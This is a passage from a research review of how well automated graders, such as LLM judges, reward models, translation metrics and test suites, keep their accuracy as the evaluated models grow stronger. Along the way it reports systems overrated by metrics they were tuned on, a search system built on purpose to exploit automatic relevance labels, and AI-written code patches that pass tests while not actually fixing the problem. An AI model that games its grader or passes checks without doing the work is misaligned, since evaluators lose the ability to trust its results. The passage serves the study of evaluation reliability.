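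The same team's grader, given a reference solution and marking guidelines, did much better at scoring whole models. On advanced problems, its average scores for 14 public models had a 0.93 correlation with the experts' scores, but the experts' scores ranged from 3% to 66%, and a spread that wide makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation was 0.87 across 170 of the company's internal systems. Averaging over 30 problems also evens out random errors in single grades, though it can't remove a consistent tendency to favour one model.

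*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) used the same kind of grader on proofs from a system built on Gemini models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the grader's scores closely matched those of experts who graded blind. This is evidence that graders don't inevitably become less accurate as models get stronger. But the paper also notes that in Luong and colleagues' results, the grader's and experts' scores diverged for the Deep Think models and for one system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Experts gave those three systems the highest scores on the advanced problems.

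Results were less encouraging for university-level proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded answers to 272 problems from five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Seven automated graders marked the same proofs against detailed rubrics. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader, still passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%.

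These rates pool all five evaluated models. For the best one, Gemini 3.0 Pro, graders gave an average score of 0.957 out of 1, compared with 0.91 from the experts. The inflation was greatest in subjects where models often failed. As a grader, Llama 4 Maverick inflated scores by 0.36 in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27% of the problems. In complex analysis, where models did well, some graders were harsher than the experts by about 0.15. This is partly arithmetic, since a grader can only inflate scores where there are failures to overlook.

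Newer graders still have this problem. On three sets of expert-marked olympiad proofs, Naik and colleagues measured balanced accuracies from 77% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small open graders accepted flawed proofs 13 percentage points more often than frontier graders, but rejected correct ones about as often or less often. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which used planted errors, every model tested with ordinary prompts agreed with the experts less closely than the experts agreed with each other.

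Nie and colleagues' October 2026 results show that a grader's performance depends on the problems. They had gpt-oss-120b judge each solution many times and rejected those with the most negative votes, setting the threshold so that at most 5% of valid solutions were lost. This removed 38% of invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and 36% of invalid research-level proofs. With GPT-5 mini as the grader, the figures were 58% and 43%. They rose to 83% and 60% when GPT-5 mini first listed possible errors and then checked each one, leaving experts to find the other 40% of invalid research proofs.

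In all 11 of the OpenAI research preprints that the team reviewed, the same procedure found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had missed. Automated graders can therefore catch real errors in current research mathematics. Nobody can calculate what share of the errors the procedure found, because there is no complete list of the errors in those papers.

### Models and tasks outside the experiments

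Zhou and colleagues expect their findings to extend to any field where people can reliably define and check correctness. That excludes much of what automated graders do, such as scoring essays, advice or research plans. These tasks have no single answer for a grader to work out and compare, and experts may disagree about whether an output is good, so specificity is hard to define. The mechanism might still apply, since a business plan that reasons consistently from a bad assumption can also be persuasive. But clear and consistent reasoning is part of what makes a plan good, and these experiments can't show when a grader is right to reward it and when the grader is being misled.

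These experiments also cannot show how graders perform on a model stronger than any they include. Extending the trend gives no clear forecast, because specificity also depends on the grader, the task and the evaluated model's style. Researchers could at least test such forecasts on the 15 models by leaving out the strongest few, predicting each grader's specificity on them from the weaker ones, and measuring the error.

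The newest models may soon make too few errors to test a grader on. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics testing platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. If a model gets 98% of its proofs right, experts would have to mark about 2,500 proofs to find 50 wrong ones. MathArena used a panel of language models to help grade that olympiad, but its staff also reviewed every solution by hand because such graders have known biases.

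## Retraining, stronger graders and reference answers as ways to extend the range

If a grader misses too many of a stronger model's mistakes, evaluators can retrain it on that model's answers, switch to a more capable grader, or give the existing grader a correct answer to compare against. Each remedy has some experimental support, but evaluators still need to check the grader again.

### Reward models

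Developers first met this problem in training. A reward model is an automated grader that scores a language model's outputs during training, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In its Llama 2 report (2023), Meta warned that a reward model quickly loses accuracy unless it is trained on outputs from the latest version of the language model. Meta therefore collected new human comparisons of the latest version's answers before each further round of training.

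A grader probably becomes unreliable faster when it is used for training than when it is used for evaluation. Training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates, whereas a new model being evaluated on a benchmark has usually had no exposure to the benchmark's grader. Meta's experience therefore doesn't show how quickly a benchmark grader becomes unreliable.

### The shelf-life experiment

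In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh and colleagues measured this directly. They had nine open models answer each problem 20 times in DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Four weak models got 17% to 26% right, and five strong ones, mostly newer, got 42% to 50%.

Each grader had to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same model, one correct and one incorrect. It saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The weak and strong test sets covered the same questions, none of which had appeared in training, so harder questions can't explain a difference between the two scores.

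The researchers trained graders from three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B (8B means 8 billion parameters). GPT-4o supplied example verdicts with explanations. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the grader to imitate the correct verdicts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer a correct verdict to an incorrect one on the same pair. A third method combines the two. Applying each method to each base model gave nine graders trained on weak models' answers and nine trained on strong models' answers.

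Write A(W, S) for the accuracy of a grader trained on weak models' answers and tested on strong models' answers, and so on. The study's four measures are then:

- future-proofing, A(W, S) − A(W, W), the change in an old grader's accuracy when stronger models write the answers
- refresh advantage, A(S, S) − A(W, S), the gain from retraining when grading the new answers
- backward compatibility, A(S, W) − A(W, W), the gain or loss from retraining when grading the old answers
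- compatibility shift, A(S, W) − A(S, S), the change in a retrained grader's accuracy when it goes back to the old answers

The combined method gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Base model | Trained on | Weak models' answers | Strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no grading examples | 30.8 | 27.8 |
| | weak models' answers | 58.5 | 55.3 |
| | strong models' answers | 57.6 | 59.3 |
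| Ministral-8B | no grading examples | 33.8 | 29.1 |
| | weak models' answers | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| | strong models' answers | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | no grading examples | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| | weak models' answers | 71.4 | 65.2 |
| | strong models' answers | 68.5 | 71.1 |

All nine old graders did worse on the strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points and by 3.6 on average. With 2,500 pairs in each test set, chance can move a single accuracy by about 2 points, so it could explain the smallest individual drops. Retraining raised accuracy on the strong models' answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The largest gain was Ministral-8B's with the combined method, according to the paper's table of accuracies (the text incorrectly names Mistral-24B). On the weak models' answers, the retrained graders scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old ones, so they could replace the old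 graders with little loss of accuracy.

Even after retraining, the best grader failed on 29% of pairs. Retraining also took 70,000 pairs with known verdicts. Those verdicts are easy to get when an answer key exists, but in a field where experts must supply them, retraining would take far more labels than checking the grader does.

### Out of range, or harder to grade?

A grader might do worse on strong models' answers because they differ from the answers it was trained on. The answers might also be harder for any grader to judge, because the wrong ones are as well argued as the right ones. Retraining can only fix the first problem.

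Comparing the old and retrained graders on the same strong answers helps to separate these explanations, because it holds the difficulty of the answers constant. In six of the nine cases, retraining gained more than the old grader had lost in moving from weak to strong answers. In a seventh, Mistral-24B with the combined method, it gained nearly as much (5.9 points against 6.2). The clearest exception was Llama-3.1-8B with SFT alone, which lost 4.2 points and regained only 0.3, either because the strong answers were harder or because SFT taught it little.

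The retrained graders were on average 1.1 points worse on weak models' answers. If strong models' answers were simply better training material, the graders should have improved on the weak models' answers too.

The accuracies also allow a rough estimate of each cause's share. The old graders did 3.6 points worse on strong answers than on weak ones, while the retrained graders did 1.6 points better. If a mismatch costs the same in both directions, then

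mismatch + extra difficulty = 3.6

mismatch − extra difficulty = 1.6

which puts the mismatch at 2.6 points and the extra difficulty at 1.0. The base models support the idea that some of the difficulty is real. Before any training as graders, they already scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the strong answers.

This test suits graders trained specifically to grade. Many benchmarks instead use a general model with written instructions, which has no grading data to become outdated. An evaluator can still compare two such graders on the same answers, but the newer one may do better simply because it is more capable.

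### A second subject, and new questions

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMLU-Pro with Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. The old graders again did worse on strong models' answers, but only by 0.1 to 1.8 points, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. The researchers think the effect is smaller because MMLU-Pro tests knowledge more than reasoning. It could also be smaller because these graders were trained on 10,000 examples instead of 70,000 and were less accurate to begin with, so their accuracy may have had less room to fall.

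New questions reduced grader accuracy more than new models did. On DeepScaleR, graders trained on weak models' answers were on average 4.6 points less accurate on unseen questions than on new answers to questions from their training. For Mistral-24B trained on strong answers with the combined method, the gap was 10.2 points. A grader may have learned the answers to the questions it was trained on, which would give it something like an answer key. A team that retrains its grader on one benchmark should therefore not expect the same accuracy on another.

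### Continued training

Instead of starting again, a team can give the old grader some further training on new answers. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO on DeepScaleR and concluded that it adapts graders to old and new answers in a more balanced way. Their accuracies are less encouraging:

| Base model | Gain on strong answers from continued training | Gain from full retraining |
|---|---|---|
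| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.7 | 4.4 |

The gap between weak and strong answers narrowed for all three graders, but for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B this was mostly because they got worse on the weak answers, by 1.1 and 1.7 points. With another setting of the training method, these two graders did worse on both kinds of answer than before the extra training. The researchers ran only one further pass through the new data, and a longer run might do better. On this evidence, continued training takes few resources to try, but a team should compare the result with the old grader before adopting it.

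Training a model on new material can also leave outdated information in place. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts and then trained them on changed versions. The models gave the new answer when asked for the fact, but when asked to check proposed answers, they often accepted both the old and the new. A grader updated this way could pass out-of-date answers even though it would answer the question correctly itself.

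### Replacing the grader with a stronger model

The shelf-life results offer some support for using a bigger grader. Mistral-24B, trained only on weak models' answers, scored 65.2% on strong models' answers, while the two smaller graders reached 59.3% and 60.9% even after retraining with the same method. But Mistral-24B also had the largest drop of all nine graders, so its size gave it a higher starting score without protecting it against the shift to strong models' answers. Without training as a grader, it scored 38.0%.

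General models differ much more, as GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did on olympiad proofs, so replacing an old grader with a current one can recover a lot of accuracy. The gain may not last, since GPT-4o's advantage shrank in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The old grader's accuracy figure also doesn't apply to the new one.

### Giving the grader the answer

A reference answer is a worked solution or sample answer that the grader can compare with the output. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues tested how much reference answers help graders. They wrote 160 difficult business and finance questions with expert answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the MT-Bench reference answers, and 15 of those 40 were wrong or inconsistent, so the researchers corrected them by hand. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts with finance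 degrees marked each response.

Five of the models then served as graders, using no reference, one they had written themselves, or the human one. The human reference raised every grader's agreement with the analysts, almost entirely on questions the grader couldn't answer itself. When GPT-4o chose between a right and a wrong response using its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 on the others. An average over all questions hides this weakness if the grader can answer most of them. A stronger evaluated model will also be right on more of the questions the grader can't answer.

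A good reference answer can make up for a large difference in capability between graders. When marking single responses, the small Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached a kappa of 0.63, while GPT-4o with its own references reached 0.52. When choosing between two responses, GPT-4o scored higher, at 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56. GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written references once people had confirmed that they were correct.

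These figures probably overstate the benefit of reference answers somewhat. The analysts marked with the same reference answers and were told to treat them as correct even if they spotted an error. That alone would make a grader with those references agree with the analysts more often.

Later studies mostly confirm that reference answers help graders. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that references raised the average accuracy of 11 open graders on tasks without a checkable answer, and that human-edited references improved every frontier grader tested. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that graders in three languages gave wrong answers too much credit when they had no reference. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally matched human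 judgments. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, the weaker open model Qwen3-32B used reference answers to grade 300 answers from the stronger GPT-5.2 and agreed with human labels on 92.7% of them.

### Does a stronger grader still help once it has the answer?

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) compared cheap and expensive graders on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Six configurations of two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, wrote answers and graded them all against the official scoring standard. Six configurations of the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then graded the same answers and gave nearly the same marks.

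Lin also removed parts of the scoring standard for 12 of the questions and had the cheaper graders mark the answers again. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between answers, and a value of 1 means the graders are interchangeable. Reliability was 0.880 with the full standard and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, marks rose by 7% of the maximum, and the amount of reasoning the grader did mattered again.

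The study had no human markers, so it shows only that cheap and expensive graders agree, though they could all be making the same mistakes. Lin did check the ends of the scale. Blank answer sheets always got zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. Neither check covers plausible answers with subtle errors, which a strong model is likely to produce.

Even with reference answers, a grader's capability still matters for finer judgments. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), people graded 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect, and two models graded the same answers using reference answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human grade 69% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 54%. When correct and incomplete counted as the same grade, both matched about 84% of the time.

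Reference answers also help graders less with long arguments than with short answers. Even with detailed rubrics, the graders in Gonzalez and colleagues' study passed many flawed proofs. A proof can reach the expected conclusion through an invalid step, and a reference solution that takes a different route may not help the grader find the error.

None of these experiments measured the same grader's specificity on weak and strong models, with and without a reference. Such a comparison would show directly whether a reference stops the decline that Zhou and colleagues found or only raises accuracy on every model.

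### Wrong and incomplete references

A bad reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues edited the human references to look similar but lead to wrong answers. Kappa was 0.21 with these references and 0.46 without any, because the graders rejected many correct responses. A reference from another question did less harm. GPT-4o occasionally overruled a bad reference. When one reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and a retirement account, GPT-4o pointed out the errors and accepted the correct response.

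Overruling the reference is useful only when the grader's own answer is more accurate. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether 13 graders would follow a reference that contradicted their own answers. They replaced the correct answers to factual questions with other names or terms, and asked the graders to mark responses strictly by the new reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Most errors came from rejecting responses that matched the replacement. Clearer instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem.

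The researchers call this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but their newest grader, GPT-5, fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same test. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering lost 14 points, compared with 49 for the ordinary version.

For a weak grader marking a strong model, the more relevant conflict is between a correct reference and the grader's own wrong answer. Lee and colleagues came close to testing this when they took questions on which a grader's answer differed from the original reference and replaced the reference with the grader's answer. The grader was about equally accurate with either reference, so disagreeing with the original one did little to reduce its accuracy. Perhaps graders stick to their own answers mainly when they are confident, and are less confident on the questions they get wrong.

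A reference can also be correct but list only one of several acceptable answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders that compared 624 short answers with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out valid answers. A grader without a reference tends instead to accept wrong answers. Adding references may therefore raise specificity on a strong model while lowering sensitivity, especially if the model often finds valid answers that the question's author didn't think of.

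False rejections are at least easier to find. If almost every match is correct, experts can concentrate on the outputs the grader rejected, and a strong model will have relatively few of those.

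## The long record: automatic metrics for translation and search as systems improved

The experiments so far span a model generation or two, but machine translation has a much longer record. Researchers in that field call their automated graders automatic metrics, and they have compared these metrics with human ratings of new systems every year since 2007. Translation software has since gone from hand-written rules to large language models, so this record is a good place to check whether graders lose accuracy as systems improve.

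### The yearly comparison

For the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), research groups and companies translate a fresh set of texts, people rate the translations, and the organisers check how closely each metric's scores for the systems follow the systems' average human ratings.

The best-known metric, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, note that BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, yet its correlation with human ratings of English-German translation varied from year to year between 2006 and 2016. Early contests included strong rule-based systems that tended to get low BLEU scores, which may explain the low correlations up to 2012. Few such systems were left by 2016. BLEU's agreement with human ratings seems to have depended more on the kind of system than on the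 system's quality.

In 2019, the organisers ranked the systems by human rating and recalculated the metrics' correlation with those ratings as they dropped the worst systems. Leading metrics had correlations of about 0.9 over all systems. But in 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the group shrank, and among the best four systems it was close to zero or negative.

### The same metric, a lower correlation

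A correlation can fall this way even if the metric is exactly as accurate as before. Treat a metric's score as the system's true quality plus a random error. The correlation between score and quality is then

correlation = spread of quality / √(spread of quality² + spread of error²)

where both spreads are standard deviations. If the error is always 3 points and quality has a spread of 10, the correlation is 10/√109, or 0.96. Among top systems with a spread of 2, it is 2/√13, or 0.55. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

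Small groups add a second problem, because a correlation over four systems varies a lot by chance. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the figures are:

| Spread of true quality | Correlation | Chance of a negative correlation among four systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 30% |

With a spread of 2, about three of 18 language pairs would show a negative correlation by chance. Errors in the human ratings would make this worse, since they also matter more when the systems are close.

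Better evidence of lost accuracy would come from comparing pairs of systems that are equally far apart in true quality. A metric with an error of 3 puts two systems 2 points apart in the right order 68% of the time. If the same metric were right only 59% of the time on strong systems 2 points apart, its error would have doubled to 6. A fall in correlation as the spread of quality grew would also be evidence, because range restriction lowers correlation when the spread shrinks. A third option is to compare two metrics on the same systems, where the spread is the same for both.

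### Rolling windows and outliers

Mathur and colleagues reanalyzed the 2019 data by moving a window of fixed size, four or eight systems, from the worst systems to the best, rather than shrinking the group. The correlation was steadier with larger windows but had no consistent trend with quality. In German-English, BLEU agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth, but replacing the fifth-ranked system with the top-ranked one changed the correlation to −1.

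The pattern across languages also didn't fit the idea that metrics fail on strong systems. As weaker systems were removed, the correlation rose for English-Chinese, where the best systems were close to human quality, and fell for English-Kazakh, where even the best were far below it.

The researchers also found that a few very bad systems had inflated some of the overall correlations. They counted a system as an outlier if its human score was more than 2.5 robust standard deviations from the median (a measure of spread that the outliers themselves can't distort much). English-German had two such systems out of 22:

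| Metric | Correlation, all 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

Removing the outliers also narrows the range of quality, so correlations should fall somewhat. But YiSi-1 still reached 0.92 on the remaining 20 systems, so they must have differed enough for a good metric to rank them. YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference, gave no useful information about their order. Its correlation of 0.92 with the outlier included came from identifying one very bad system. An outlier can also hide a metric's accuracy. In Gujarati-English, removing the outlier raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

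None of this proves that metrics are reliable on strong systems. Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to settle the question by this method. They also point out that earlier work on single sentences found metrics better at distinguishing among good translations than among bad ones.

### Expert ratings and human translations

The human ratings were part of the problem. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators re-examined outputs from the 2020 contest in two language pairs. They saw whole documents and marked every error, up to five per segment. The penalty was usually five points for a major error and one for a minor error.

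Their rankings differed sharply from the contest's. In Chinese-English, crowd workers had ranked a professional human translation last, behind eight machine systems. The experts ranked it first, with 3.6 error points per segment against 5.0 for the best machine. The ranking of the metrics also changed completely, and most metrics agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd workers did. The metrics' average rank correlation with the human ratings (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse) rose from 0.31 to 0.44 in Chinese-English and from 0.44 to 0.64 in English-German. Some of the metrics' apparent errors had been the raters' errors, a problem that also occurs in other fields.

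These correlations covered only machine translations. When the researchers added human ones, the average correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.16 in Chinese-English and from 0.64 to 0.12 in English-German. Range restriction can't explain the drop, because the human translations were clearly better than the rest. Adding them widened the range of quality, which should have raised the correlation.

The size of the fall shows how badly the metrics misjudged the human translations. Eight machine systems form 28 pairs, and a tau of 0.44 means that a metric orders about 12 more of them correctly than incorrectly. Adding one human translation makes eight new pairs. For the average tau over all 36 pairs to drop to 0.16, a typical metric must have ranked the human translation below about seven of the eight machine systems, although the experts had ranked it above all of them.

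This is strong evidence that accuracy measured on machine translations didn't carry over to better translations by humans, but weaker evidence that it wouldn't carry over to better machine systems. Two human translators may word the same text quite differently, which lowers scores on any metric that counts words shared with a reference. A stronger machine system might stay closer to the usual wording.

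### Recognising a translation without errors

Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, tested metrics on individual translations instead of using correlations across systems. They chose translations in which human annotators had found no errors, which made up between 19% and 63% of the WMT collections they used. A perfect metric would give all of these its highest score. The researchers accepted any score of at least 0.99 on a scale of 0 to 1, but 9 of the 15 metrics failed to give such scores.

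For some metrics, this is partly because of how their scores are scaled. BLEU gives full marks only when the wording matches the reference, so a correct translation worded differently can't reach 0.99, though a user could choose a lower cut-off. The results for the other six are more informative. Some, such as xCOMET-XL, were usually right when they gave a top score but missed many error-free translations. Others, such as MaTESe, gave top scores to most error-free translations but also to many flawed ones.

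GEMBA-MQM, which asks GPT-4 to list a translation's errors, had the best balance. But it often gave GPT-4's own translations a perfect score when people had marked errors in them. Its scoring mistakes depended on which model had written the translation, so the calibration invariance discussed earlier didn't hold.

The study also compared how well metrics ranked several translations of the same English text into German. Over all translations, COMET and GEMBA-MQM each had a correlation of 0.46 with human scores, so a validation on the full range would have found no difference between them. Among translations without major errors, COMET's correlation fell to 0.20 and GEMBA-MQM's to 0.37. Range restriction presumably explains part of both declines, since many good translations have nearly the same human score. It doesn't explain the gap between the two metrics, because both ranked the same translations.

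### 2025: systems trained on the metrics

By 2025, the best translation systems were large language models, and so were many of the metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat the professional human translation in 10 of 16 language pairs. There were too many systems for people to rate them all, so the organisers first ranked them automatically. For most languages, they combined five metrics, including two language-model judges.

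A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Human raters often disagreed, as these examples of translation from English show:

| Target language | Automatic place | Place with human raters | Human score | Best human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 89.2 |
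| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 78.5 |

It was still a good system, the best of the small open ones in ten language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the automatic ranking overrated it because its developers had used metrics as the training signal. They used variants of the ranking's own metrics: a larger version of one, and a GEMBA judge that ran on a different language model from the organisers' judges. Replacing the model behind a judge may therefore not be enough to remove this kind of bias.

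The organisers had expected some of this. Three months before the conference, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that the automatic scores could favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to pick one.

In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) measured how much such tuning affected the metrics. They first scored each metric by how often it agreed with people about which of two translation systems was better, adjusting for how certain each verdict was. They then repeated the calculation using only systems that had probably not been tuned to any metric, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

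| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF (shared letter sequences) | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 (trained on human ratings) | 0.709 | 0.770 |

COMET-22 improved by 0.06, while the other two hardly changed. Developers often tune systems to COMET and its relatives, but rarely to an old metric like chrF. The untuned group included some of the strongest systems in the contest, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, so the harm to COMET-22, at least, seems to have come from tuning rather than from strength alone.

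References had also become less dependable. Human translations were in the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. Lavie and colleagues compared languages where the reference ranked first with languages where it ranked low. BLEU and chrF scored about 0.15 lower in the second group, while GPT-4.1, which graded without references, scored only 0.03 lower. The reference may not be the only cause, because the two groups contain different languages. Still, a metric that rewards similarity to a reference can penalize a system for translating better than the reference's author.

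The low Arabic score probably has another cause. Lavie and colleagues found that systems often wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, or wrote Serbian in the wrong alphabet. The automatic ranking had not flagged these failures as serious. On Serbian, a second human rater identified the disastrous translations with an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 86%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for chrF. The organisers describe wrong-language output as a new issue that year, so earlier validations would have provided little evidence about it.

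However, the 2025 results don't show a general decline. GPT-4.1 ranked systems better than any older metric did, though it did worse than chrF on single passages, a result the organisers couldn't fully explain. These figures cover about 20 systems per language pair, from excellent to unusable, so they don't guarantee that GPT-4.1 can order the best three.

### The 2026 contest

People still rated translations in the 2026 contest. In the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, the organisers' report on the translation systems is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", and their report on graders is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

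A grader that does well in the contest can quickly become a developer's main metric. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a new family of translation models, validates its grader, TransRubric, on the WMT26 data for eight language directions. It then uses TransRubric as the primary metric throughout, including on a benchmark without reference translations. Using the grader on the new models extrapolates from the validation results, though not far, since the validation data were only months old.

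### The same dispute in search

To test a search engine, someone has to label which documents are relevant to each query. The engine scores well if it ranks the relevant documents near the top. For decades, human assessors have done the labelling for TREC, a yearly search evaluation organised by NIST. Upadhyay and colleagues compared the assessors' 2024 labels with those from UMBRELA, a labelling tool based on a language model. The competing systems ranked in much the same order under both sets of labels, and the researchers concluded that the automatic labels could replace the manual ones.

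In their reply, *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), Clarke and Dietz doubted that the evidence supported such a broad conclusion, particularly if researchers use the labelled collection to measure future improvements. The translation record supports their caution. A high correlation over all systems may come mostly from telling good systems from bad ones, while a researcher with a new method needs to know whether it beats the current best. A low correlation among the top few systems wouldn't prove that the labels are worse there, because the measured differences between those systems may be due to chance. Human assessors would have to label more queries for those systems until the differences were clearly larger than chance.

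Their second objection is that developers who know the grader can exploit it. Clarke and Dietz designed a system to exploit automatic labelling and entered it in TREC, where it received an artificially high score. The ten-question test described earlier has the same weakness. An engine that sorts documents by the grader's own labels gets a perfect score, and a better engine loses credit wherever it corrects one of the grader's mistakes.

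Translation developers reached a similar position through ordinary training, without intending to cheat. Lavie and colleagues advise them not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. This advice is hard for outside evaluators to follow because they often don't know which graders a company used to train its model.

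## Audits of working benchmarks after newer models arrived

Evaluators can check a benchmark's grades without knowing how a company trained its model, by having experts regrade the model's outputs. Several teams have done this for benchmarks in current use. The most detailed audit covers SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. Its grader is a suite of tests, not a language model, and accepts a model's patch (a proposed change to the code) if every test passes. Human reviewers had screened out tests that would reject a valid fix, which protects sensitivity but does not improve specificity.

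### Maintainers' verdicts on passing patches

The research organisation METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers of three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches much as they would in their normal work. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The main analysis uses only the 265 patches that passed the tests and assumes that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed. The other 31 patches, which covered 27 tasks, had failed, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those tasks.

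Reviewers are inconsistent, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7), and the gap grew by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5).

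Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to measure. The mix of these problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had functional faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

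### Is the gap growing?

The growth of 9.6 points a year is less than two standard errors from zero, and it depends heavily on which patches the analysis includes:

| Patches included | Average gap (points) | Growth per year (points) | Standard error of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Record-setting models only | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
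| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The record-setting group leaves out only GPT-5. The group's growth figure is so uncertain that it fits both a steady gap and a rapidly widening one. The differences between projects may partly reflect differences between maintainers, since one reviewed all the Sphinx patches and another reviewed all the pytest patches. METR calls the trend weak evidence.

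A widening gap also wouldn't show that passing patches had become more likely to be bad. If half of all passing patches are bad, the gap is 20 points for a model that passes 40% of tasks and 35 points for one that passes 70%. The audited models passed between about 32% and 66% of the tasks, and a linear fit shows their pass rates rising by roughly 28 points a year. The average gap is about 43% of the average pass rate. If the gap had been 43% of every model's pass rate, it would have grown by about 12 points a year, slightly more than it did.

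A constant share of bad passes is still a problem, because it means that specificity falls as the pass rate rises. In the example where half of all passes are bad, suppose the tests never reject a good patch. If the first model has a 40% pass rate, 80 of every 100 patches are bad and the tests catch 60 of them, a specificity of 75%. If the second has a 70% pass rate, 65 are bad and the tests catch only 30, a specificity of 46%. An evaluator who applied the Rogan-Gladen correction with the first model's error rates would estimate the second model's accuracy at 60%, when it is 35%. Halving the pass rate would give the right accuracy for both models. The audit's results look more like a constant share of bad passes than like the constant error rates that calibration invariance requires.

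### The share merged, model by model

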